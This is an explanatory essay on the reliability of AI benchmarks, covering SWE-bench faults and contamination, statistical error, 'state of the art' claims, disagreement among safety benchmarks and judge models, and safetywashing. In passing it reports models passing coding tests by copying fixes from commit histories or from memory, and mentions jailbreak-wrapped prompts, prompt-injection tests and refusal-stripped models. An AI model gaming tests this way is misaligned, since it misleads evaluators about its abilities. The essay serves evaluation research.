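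By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an investigation into the remaining failures, covering the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

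In 49 of these tasks, the hidden tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed from the original fix in unimportant details. One task asked for a change to how a tool reads Python code, and its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. A model could solve the problem and still fail by choosing another name. In 26 other tasks, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description hadn't required. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, while the tests covered three.

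These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and failed all of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. In that sense the benchmark was close to saturation at about 81%, though that score can appear to leave plenty of room for improvement. The ceiling is uncertain, because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the tasks and some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a description of how the research group runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of tasks are faulty and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

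OpenAI suspected contamination because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the nearly impossible tasks. One of these, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which the model had probably learned from the project's public release notes.

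OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns, while a judge model checked for signs of memorisation. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one Django task when given only its identification number.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks showed strong contamination, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores. Recalling a fix under repeated questioning also doesn't prove that a model used the memory when it took the test. But OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, which is especially damaging when the tests are faulty. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a weaker model that remembers the name passes while a stronger model that doesn't remember it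 fails. Such cases could easily decide the order near the top of the leaderboard, where models already solve most of the sound tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the 80.3% score

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit that found about 30% of the tasks broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Engineers judged 249 of these to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents, with a human making the final decision, put the number at 200. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an outside audit that found 15–24% of all the tasks unsolvable as written.

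If the audit is right, the top score is higher than it should be. With 249 broken tasks, 65.9% of the benchmark is sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, worth 14.4 points. Some broken tasks have lenient tests that accept incomplete solutions, and the engineers most often named this as the main fault for tasks making up 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the model passed all of these, it would still have needed about five points from tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. It could have passed those from memory or by guessing well, or the reviewers could have made mistakes.

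The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models also passed by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Epoch AI deletes the later history before running SWE-bench Verified to prevent this. Scores obtained with and without that history aren't comparable, even on the same benchmark.

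Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings for both benchmarks without the labels for individual tasks. Outside assessors therefore can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish what its auditors found, which unstated requirements its tests enforce, what checks it made for leaked questions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be the most useful to an assessor because if one system leads another on all 731 tasks but trails it on the sound ones, the leaderboard ranks them in the wrong order.

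Developers already disclose some of the problem in footnotes. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation next to the SWE-Bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement, and Anthropic said in its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement that its checks had flagged some tasks in several versions of SWE-bench.

### Checking for contamination

Contamination raises test scores without raising ability by the same amount, so it can make a benchmark look saturated before it is. It distorts a comparison most when one model was trained on more of the questions than the other. If both were trained on all of them, their scores may be close and equally uninformative.

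Assessors usually can't inspect the training data, but they can look for its effects, for example by comparing scores on questions that resemble public training data with scores on questions that don't. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for two well-known coding benchmarks and found performance gaps of 32–62.5%. The familiar questions may also be easier, which could explain part of such a gap.

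Assessors can also reword the existing questions, which takes less work than writing new ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes benchmark scores as a mixture of memorised text, real generalisation and reliance on the surface form of questions. In its experiments, sensitivity to changes in wording rose with contamination. If model A drops from 92% to 80% on reworded questions and model B drops only from 90% to 89%, A's original lead probably came partly from familiarity with the questions. A small drop is weaker evidence that the test is uncontaminated, since a model may have learned the answer well enough to recognise the question in any wording.

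Private questions avoid most contamination, but if a developer keeps its own benchmark private, an assessor can't tell whether the questions are any good. Ganhotra points to several recent launches with scores on internal coding tests that nobody outside the company can check.

### These questions, or questions of this kind

Even on a clean benchmark with a fair scorer, "A is more accurate than B" can refer to the test's own questions or to all questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST report AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

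The two have different sources of error. A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and this affects both measures. Generalized accuracy has an additional error, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder for the model. If $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between repeated answers to the same question, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions, and each of $n$ questions is asked $k$ times, the standard errors are

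$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}} \qquad SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}}$$

Repetition reduces only the terms that contain $k$. For a model with 92% accuracy on 400 questions, if the two variances are equal:

| Runs per question | Error for these 400 questions | Error for questions of this kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.96 points | 1.36 points |
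| 10 | 0.30 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

Suppose an assessor runs A and B ten times each and gets averages of 92% and 90%. Assuming the two results are independent, the gap is 4.4 standard errors for accuracy on these 400 questions but only 1.3 for accuracy on questions of this kind in general. A is almost certainly better on this test, but the assessor doesn't know whether A would be better on another test like it. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy.

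Rerunning a saturated benchmark many times can therefore make one system look like a convincing winner. That result is enough for a claim about the test itself, for example if a contract specifies a score on those exact questions. For a claim about ability, the assessor needs more questions. The generalized error also assumes that the existing questions are like a random sample of all questions of that kind, but benchmark creators rarely choose them at random.

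The balance between repeating questions and adding new ones depends on the task. NIST's summary compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables of penguins, the models were consistent on each question but varied more from question to question, so extra questions would help more. On logical fallacies, they were less consistent on the same question, so extra runs would help more.

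Replacing a saturated test with questions that people find harder may not restore the differences between models. On GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models in the NIST study. It is better to test new questions on several strong models and see whether the models' results differ, as long as the assessor doesn't select questions because a particular model fails them.

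### "State of the art"

Saturation is a particular problem for the claim that a model is "state of the art", because that claim concerns the top of the ranking, where the gaps are smallest. On one leaderboard for MMLU, the gap between the first two models was 0.0007, or 0.07 percentage points. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, argues that readers take the phrase to mean more than a slightly higher average, and tests three things they might expect:

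- The lead is large enough to matter. Oh divides the average lead by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks, and requires more than 0.2.
- The leader usually wins. It should do better on more than 60% of the tasks.
- The lead doesn't depend on a few results. Reversing the order should require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

A model can have the highest average score even when its lead is small relative to the variation between tasks, it loses most tasks, and removing one task would change the ranking. Suppose model A beats model B by 30 points on one of ten tasks and loses by 2 points on each of the other nine. A's average is 1.2 points higher, but that lead is only 0.12 standard deviations of the score differences across tasks. A wins only 10% of the tasks, and B has the higher average if that one task is removed.

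Oh applied these tests to every pair among the leading models on ten leaderboards, covering language, images, speech, video, tables and time series. At least one test failed in about 52% of the 1,702 pairs. The rate was lower on the two leaderboards for language models, at 39% of pairs on MMLU and 44% on LiveBench. On MMLU, failures were most common among the ten highest-ranked models.

Using more tasks made little difference. Oh recalculated the MMLU results with as few as seven of its 57 subjects and found similar failure rates.

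The thresholds are conventional, and failing a test doesn't always count against the leader. A company that needs one model for many tasks may reasonably care only about the average, while one that wants a chemistry tutor should look at the chemistry questions, whichever model leads overall. Oh's main recommendation is easy to follow. When the evidence is a higher average, assessors should write "ranks first on this benchmark" and add how often the model wins and by how much. The tests need results for several tasks, so assessors can't use them on a benchmark that reports one score.

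Calling a model "state of the art" implies a comparison with all current models, including those that aren't on the leaderboard. If the leaderboard hasn't added new models for six months, ranking first on it is poor evidence that a model is state of the art, however large its lead.

### Comparisons, mastery and dangerous capabilities

Saturation mainly limits a benchmark's use for comparing models. If two models both refuse all 100 prompts in a privacy benchmark, the assessor can't tell which is less likely to help with a privacy violation and should report a tie. The tie doesn't show that the models are equally safe, because they may respond differently to more persuasive requests. A small gap near the maximum score can also reflect a large difference in practice. A model that scores 98.2% on MATH-500 makes more than twice as many errors as one that scores 99.2%, which could matter to someone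 running millions of calculations, although 500 questions are too few to establish that the difference is real.

The same privacy result can still support a threshold claim. With no failures in 100 prompts, the 95% upper limit on each model's unsafe rate is about 3%, so the assessor can reasonably say both models help with fewer than 5% of requests of this kind. A saturated benchmark can also support a claim of mastery. A score of 99.2% on 500 valid and unfamiliar questions is strong evidence that a model can solve problems like them, and Akhtar and colleagues regard this sort of saturation as progress. But they also list MATH-500 as contaminated, which makes it difficult to claim mastery from its scores. Scores around 79% on a stagnated benchmark don't support a claim of mastery, even if its saturation index is 0.99.

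Assessors testing for dangerous capabilities often use tasks that are easier than the harm they are worried about. If a model can't break into a simple practice system, it probably can't break into a well-defended one, so a low score helps to rule the danger out. Once a model passes nearly everything, assessors can no longer make that argument. The high score doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-defended system either, so they need harder tests or another kind of evidence. The old test may still help to rule out the danger for weaker models that fail it.

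Cybersecurity benchmarks have become saturated. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that leading models were becoming too capable for the hacking benchmarks. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, says the model scored about 100% on the benchmark Cybench and quotes Anthropic as saying it can "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". That score counts a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. Under this rule, a model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task has a 96% chance of solving it, so a single-attempt score could still separate models that the 30-attempt score can't. But the 30-attempt rule is often the right one for ruling out danger, because an attacker can try more than once.

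Anthropic faced a similar problem in September 2026 with a test of a model's ability to run online influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company noted that the test appeared saturated and used a simulated setting.

The evidence that replaces a saturated test may be much weaker. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. People who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, but this sample was small and the respondents worked for the company whose model they were judging.

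Faulty questions are also more dangerous in safety assessments. OpenAI originally used SWE-bench Verified to help assess whether models could act autonomously in risky ways. A hidden test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable than it is, which is unfair in a product comparison but falsely reassuring in a safety assessment. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is and may cause a false alarm. An assessor who wants to rule out a capability should therefore read the failed tasks first, since each task wrongly marked as failed weakens the case that the model is safe.

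## Agreement: whether two benchmarks can stand in for each other

When a benchmark is saturated or full of faulty questions, an assessor will usually look for another with the same stated purpose. The replacement is safe only if both benchmarks would lead to the same conclusion. Convergent agreement is the extent to which different benchmarks meant to measure the same construct rank systems in the same order.

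Two benchmarks can rank systems in the same order but give them very different scores. Suppose one privacy benchmark gives models A, B and C unsafe rates of 30%, 22% and 10%, and another gives them 75%, 60% and 35%. Spearman's $\rho$ is 1, so either benchmark can be used to rank the models, but B stays under a 25% limit only on the first. Two benchmarks can also give similar scores but reverse the order, as when A and B get 30% and 28% on one and 28% and 30% on the other.

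### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

Two safety benchmarks usually differ in both their prompts and their scorers, so comparing their results doesn't show whether the prompts or the scorers explain a disagreement. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the two by scoring the replies to each of five benchmarks' prompts with all five benchmarks' scorers. Five of the 25 combinations were the benchmarks as released. Each model answered each prompt once and every scorer judged the same reply, so any difference between scorers on a set of prompts comes from the scoring.

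Of the 13 models, four were standard chat models, three were "abliterated" versions modified to remove much of the tendency to refuse, and six were popular fine-tuned versions, some adapted for finance or medicine.

| Scorer | Average on its own benchmark's prompts | Average on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| HarmEval | 0.568 | about 0.35 |
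| StrongREJECT | 0.211 | about 0.45 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.201 | about 0.12 |
| HEx-PHI | 2.508 on a scale of 1 to 5 | about 0.29 |

The right-hand column compares the scorers on identical replies. ForbiddenQuestions' scorer labelled nearly all of them unsafe, and JailbreakBench's about one in eight. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about how a model behaves from an unsafe rate unless the assessor names the scorer.

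No simple conversion between the scorers would fix this, because how harsh a scorer is depends on what it is scoring. HarmEval looks much harsher than StrongREJECT when each uses its own prompts, but StrongREJECT's scorer gives the higher rate on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much each model's unsafe rate varied when they changed either the scorer or the prompts and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. They call this difference suggestive, which seems right. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and a fair coin tossed 13 times would come up heads at least 8 times in 29% of trials. The evidence comes mostly from the size of the differences, which were largest for the abliterated and fine-tuned models. A test that takes size into account gave a one-sided p-value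 of 0.05.

The experiment also treats each scorer as a single unit, so it can't show whether the judge model, its instructions, the scale or the threshold caused the variation. An assessor who wants to improve a scorer can't tell from the experiment which part to change.

JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most consistent results across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict rule that a reply must contain specific harmful details. But JailbreakBench's rates are also low, so they have less room to vary. ForbiddenQuestions' scorer gives nearly everything the maximum score on every prompt set, so its results are very stable but almost useless for comparing models.

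How much the scorers agreed also depended on the prompts. They disagreed most on replies to HarmEval's prompts, with an average standard deviation of 0.197, compared with 0.107 for StrongREJECT's. HarmEval filtered its prompts with a toxicity classifier, which picked out offensive wording rather than requests with a clearly safe or unsafe answer.

An assessor whose two privacy benchmarks disagree can run a small version of this experiment. It needs only four combinations, and the replies can serve twice. Suppose the unsafe rates come out like this:

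| Prompts | Scorer from benchmark 1 | Scorer from benchmark 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark 1 | A 30%, B 22% | A 12%, B 18% |
| Benchmark 2 | A 41%, B 30% | A 15%, B 24% |

B looks safer under one scorer and A under the other, whichever prompts the assessor uses. If the gaps are larger than chance would produce, the benchmarks define harm differently, and adding prompts won't resolve the difference. The assessor should ask the company which definition it has in mind. If the order had instead changed with the prompts, the two benchmarks would probably cover different kinds of privacy violation, and the assessor could read the prompts to see which kind is closer to the company's concern.

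### Stable extremes and an unstable middle

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ranked the 13 models from least safe (1st) to safest (13th) under each combination, leaving out ForbiddenQuestions' scorer. Gemma-2-9B-IT, one of the standard chat models, always ranked between 11th and 13th, and two of the abliterated models always ranked in the first four. The finance model WiroAI-Finance spanned nine places, and the medical model Meditron3 spanned six.

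Some of this pattern is inevitable. A model at the end of a ranking can move in only one direction, and a model that has lost its tendency to refuse is likely to score far from the others on any harm benchmark. Models in the middle have scores that are closer together, so a small change in score can move them several places.

This makes a high rank correlation easy to misread. Suppose two benchmarks agree perfectly on the three safest and the three least safe of 13 models, but put the other seven in random order. The squared rank differences then sum to 56 on average, and

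$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 56}{13 \times 168} \approx 0.85$$

These two benchmarks do not agree on the order of models in the middle of the ranking, even though their overall correlation is 0.85, which most people would call strong agreement. A company choosing between two reputable models is probably comparing models that rank close together. The assessor should therefore check agreement among such models, since including a few models with no safeguards will raise the correlation without making the benchmarks any more interchangeable for that company.

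### The multitrait-multimethod test

Two benchmarks may rank models alike on privacy because both measure privacy, or because both measure a general willingness to answer. In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published a way to tell these apart, called the multitrait-multimethod test. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods. A questionnaire's shyness score, for example, should agree more with an observer's rating of shyness than with the same questionnaire's anxiety score. If it agrees more with the anxiety score, the questionnaire may be measuring how people fill in questionnaires.

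Khan and Hadfield-Menell treated harm categories as traits and benchmarks as methods. For each category, they calculated two average rank correlations. The convergent correlation is between different benchmarks on that category, and the discriminant correlation is between that category and the other categories within the same benchmark. A category passes if its convergent correlation is higher.

| Harm category | Convergent | Discriminant | Difference |
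| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |
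| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |

Fraud passes, with an agreement of 0.842, so an assessor can expect another benchmark's fraud category to rank models in broadly the same order. But the ranking probably reflects how compliant a model is in general rather than fraud in particular, because a benchmark's fraud ranking agrees almost as well with its own rankings for other harms (0.813). The result is also weak evidence about how two similar models compare, because the example with the random middle produced about the same figure.

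Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend using at least two benchmarks for illegal activity, malware and financial advice, all of which narrowly failed. The same advice makes sense for the four categories that passed, because with only 13 models, a margin of 0.029 in either direction is too small to separate a pass from a failure.

Privacy benchmarks clearly can't stand in for each other. A benchmark's privacy ranking resembles its own rankings for other harms far more than it resembles another benchmark's privacy ranking. An assessor who makes a claim about privacy therefore needs to define privacy in writing and give a reason for thinking that the chosen benchmark fits that definition.

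Random noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. By the limit from classical test theory, a measure that correlates at 0.685 with others must have a reliability of at least $0.685^2$, or 0.47. Two privacy measures with that reliability could correlate at up to 0.47, well above 0.290. (The calculation is rough, because the formula is for ordinary correlations and these are averages of rank correlations.)

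The prompts that divided the scorers most suggest a better explanation, which is that the scorers had different standards for what is unsafe. Some prompts asked how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. A scorer that penalises any substantive explanation would fail a reply that another would pass because it gives no usable steps. Other prompts asked how someone might react to having their travel history secretly collected, and the scorers differed on whether reflecting on the ethics of a harmful situation was itself unsafe.

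### How rankings of judge models change

Judge models have their own benchmarks, so an assessor could choose a judge by looking up which one agrees best with people. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested whether the ranking of judges depends on the benchmark. They ran 21 judge models on three benchmarks in which the judge compares two answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

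They ranked the judges by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement with the human labels and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, $\kappa$ is 0.6.

In the published ranks, 11 of the 21 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks, though the paper's discussion says 10. Llama 3.3 70B moved furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top two on every benchmark. The paper says that Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three, but its table ranks it 4th on RewardBench.

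Most of the differences in ranking come from MT-Bench. Spearman's $\rho$, calculated from the same table, is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only 0.50 between MT-Bench and JudgeBench and 0.51 between MT-Bench and RewardBench. An assessor could use either JudgeBench or RewardBench and get a similar ranking, at least for a group this varied.

Norman and colleagues give two reasons for the instability. First, MT-Bench barely separates the judges, with kappas from 0.376 to 0.511, while JudgeBench spreads them from 0.271 to 0.875. The judges ranked 5th to 17th on MT-Bench are all within 3.5 points of each other, so a small change in scores could have moved Llama out of 5th place. Second, the benchmarks measure different things, since a judge can agree with people about which answers are better and still miss an error in a proof. Both explanations are plausible, and the ranks alone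 can't distinguish between them.

GPT-4o-mini, the judge in three of the five safety benchmarks in the privacy case, ranked 19th, 17th and 20th. Those ranks are a reason to check its labels by hand, but they don't establish that the labels are poor, because the benchmarks that ranked it test the choice between two answers, while a safety scorer has to recognise harm in a single answer. The researchers also switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several newer judges, which might rank differently with full reasoning.

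Agreement between a judge's own repeated verdicts is even weaker evidence. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of any judge. But it favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though the comparisons were shown in both orders and neither position should have had an advantage.

### Hardt's case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt is more optimistic about rankings. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but the order of the models often does. This is his explanation for why machine learning progressed even though researchers broke the statistical rules for using test data. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" for that reason in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking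 To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

The best experiment in support comes from image recognition. The standard benchmark there, ImageNet, has 1,000 categories of pictures with carefully checked labels. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset of the same size but otherwise as different as they could make it. They chose arbitrary categories that aren't in ImageNet and selected web pictures by their captions, without anyone checking the labels. They then trained six well-known model designs on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each.

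The best design reached only about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet. But all six designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar proportion. Two unrelated orderings of six designs would match by chance only once in 720 times. Salaudeen and Hardt also cite an earlier replication of ImageNet's test set in which accuracy fell by 11% to 14% and the order hardly changed.

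They explain how this can happen by imagining two copies of a benchmark with different shares of random labels. If a share $r$ of the labels is random and there are many categories, a model with true accuracy $a$ scores about $(1-r)a$. With 40% random labels, models with true accuracies of 85% and 80% score about 51% and 48%. Both scores are far too low, but the order is right. The gap also shrinks from 5 points to 3, so the assessor needs more questions to detect it.

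The argument holds only if the errors affect all models alike, whereas the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified favoured models that had memorised the original fix.

Afolabi and Lee (2026) found in *RankShift* that storing a benchmark's correct answers in a different file format can change how models rank. They tested 16 models that convert pictures of documents into structured text, and scored the output against the same answers in two formats. When the scorer matched the text piece by piece, Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings averaged about 0.33, which means that roughly one in three pairs of models changed order. When it compared each page as one long string, $\tau$ was 0.77. Piece-by-piece matching can penalise a model that divides a page differently from the answer key, even if every word is correct, and some models' divisions differ more than others'.

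The ImageNot designs also span about a decade of progress, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt. Most are therefore far apart, and their order should be easier to reproduce than that of two current competitors. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results fit this explanation, because their rankings were dependable at the extremes and unreliable in the middle. Their scores varied about as much as Hardt would predict.

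Hardt says that the stability of the ImageNet era doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. One reason is that language models have been trained on different data, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt controlled the training data. One model may have been trained on far more text resembling a particular test than another.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed part of that inequality by training 61 open models on the same practice material for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. Average agreement between benchmarks rose from a $\tau$ of 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two maths benchmarks, $\tau$ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

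This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between capability benchmarks. The method is less helpful to an assessor, because it measures what a model could do after more training. The company in the privacy case wants to know how A and B behave as sold, and training them on a safety benchmark would change that behaviour. None of the 24 benchmarks tested safety, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many commercial models can't be fine-tuned easily. Their method is better suited to a company that plans to adapt an open model to its own work.

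### Shared flaws and general capability

If two benchmarks disagree about the same construct, at least one doesn't fully measure it. Agreement is harder to interpret because, like ranking consistency in *Benchmark²*, it can come from the mistakes of a judge model that both benchmarks use. An assessor should therefore replace the judge in one benchmark and check whether the two still agree.

Two benchmarks can also agree because scores on both depend on general capability. Capability benchmarks tend to rank models alike whatever their subject, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* cites this as the reason for Epoch's capability index. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, equal training strengthened this agreement across subjects. After it, benchmarks of language understanding agreed with each other at a $\tau$ of 0.75 and with benchmarks of question answering at 0.76. By Campbell and Fiske's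 standard, that is little evidence that either group measures a separate skill. Maths was an exception, as its two benchmarks agreed with each other at 0.84 and with any other group at 0.77 at most.

Safety benchmarks may have the same problem. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each language model a capability score and measured how closely its safety scores followed it. The calculation had three steps:

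1. They collected the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put them on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. For chat models, this one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score.
3. They calculated Spearman's $\rho$ between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always meant safer.

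The correlation with general capability was 0.787 for MT-Bench and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, both of which researchers had used to measure alignment with human preferences. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams. They found an average correlation of 0.675 among the capability benchmarks themselves, so MT-Bench was more closely correlated with general capability than capability benchmarks typically were with each other.

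"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. If scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability, a developer could train a larger model, get a better score and advertise the result as safety progress.

More capable models may really be safer in some respects, for instance because they misunderstand fewer instructions, and this could also produce a high correlation. The benchmark would then be measuring safety correctly, but an assessor who already had a capability score would learn little from it. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

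An assessor can estimate how much of the agreement between two safety benchmarks remains after allowing for capability. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between the benchmarks, and $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$ are their correlations with capability, the partial correlation is

$$\frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose two safety benchmarks correlate at 0.70 with each other and each correlates at 0.80 with capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.64 between them, and the partial correlation after controlling for capability is only 0.17. Nearly all of the agreement could therefore come from capability, which makes it weak evidence that the benchmarks measure a common safety construct.

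### Agent-safety benchmarks since *Safetywashing*

Later studies have found that safety benchmarks vary greatly in how closely their scores correlate with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests for risky tendencies in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety scores and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. This makes it very unlikely that its scores simply measure capability, but it doesn't show whether they measure safety well.

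Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked directly whether one safety benchmark could replace another in choosing a model to run an agent. They used benchmarks that test rather different behaviour:

- R-Judge gives a model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.
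- AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task an agent will carry out.

On the 18 models that completed AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. A fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, had results for too few models to compare. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest model on AgentHarm but the second worst on InjecAgent, and on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect limited ability, since an agent that can't finish a harmful task also scores as safe.

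Wang and colleagues don't fault any of the benchmarks for disagreeing, because the benchmarks were never presented as measuring the same behaviour. Reporting one of the scores as an agent's "safety" would be a mistake. Khan and Hadfield-Menell likewise cite a variance analysis that found almost no generalisation from one safety benchmark to another.

Whether R-Judge follows capability depends on how it is scored. Its official F1 score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU over 20 models, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. The F1 score has another weakness, because it gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets

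$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

For R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527 and the score is 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored below 0.690, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

The study also shows that correlations from small groups of models can be misleading. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When two rankings are unrelated, the standard error of $\rho$ is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. An assessor who runs two benchmarks on half a dozen models therefore can't learn much about whether the benchmarks are interchangeable. Some of the comparisons behind Epoch AI's finding of high agreement may also be imprecise, because Epoch AI included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five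 models in common.

The clearest agreement was between AgentHarm and a test built from StrongREJECT's prompts, each wrapped in text designed to get past a model's safeguards. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, AgentHarm through multi-step tasks and the other test through written answers. Their correlation across 19 models was 0.72 after adjusting for scores on MMLU and the science test GPQA. This correlation is much harder to attribute to general capability than the raw correlations in *Safetywashing*, though the adjustment covers only knowledge and reasoning in written tests and not skill with tools. Resampling the models' developers gives an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. An assessor could reasonably use one test to check a conclusion from the other, but the interval is too wide to justify replacing one with the other yet.

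## Combining several benchmarks instead of choosing one

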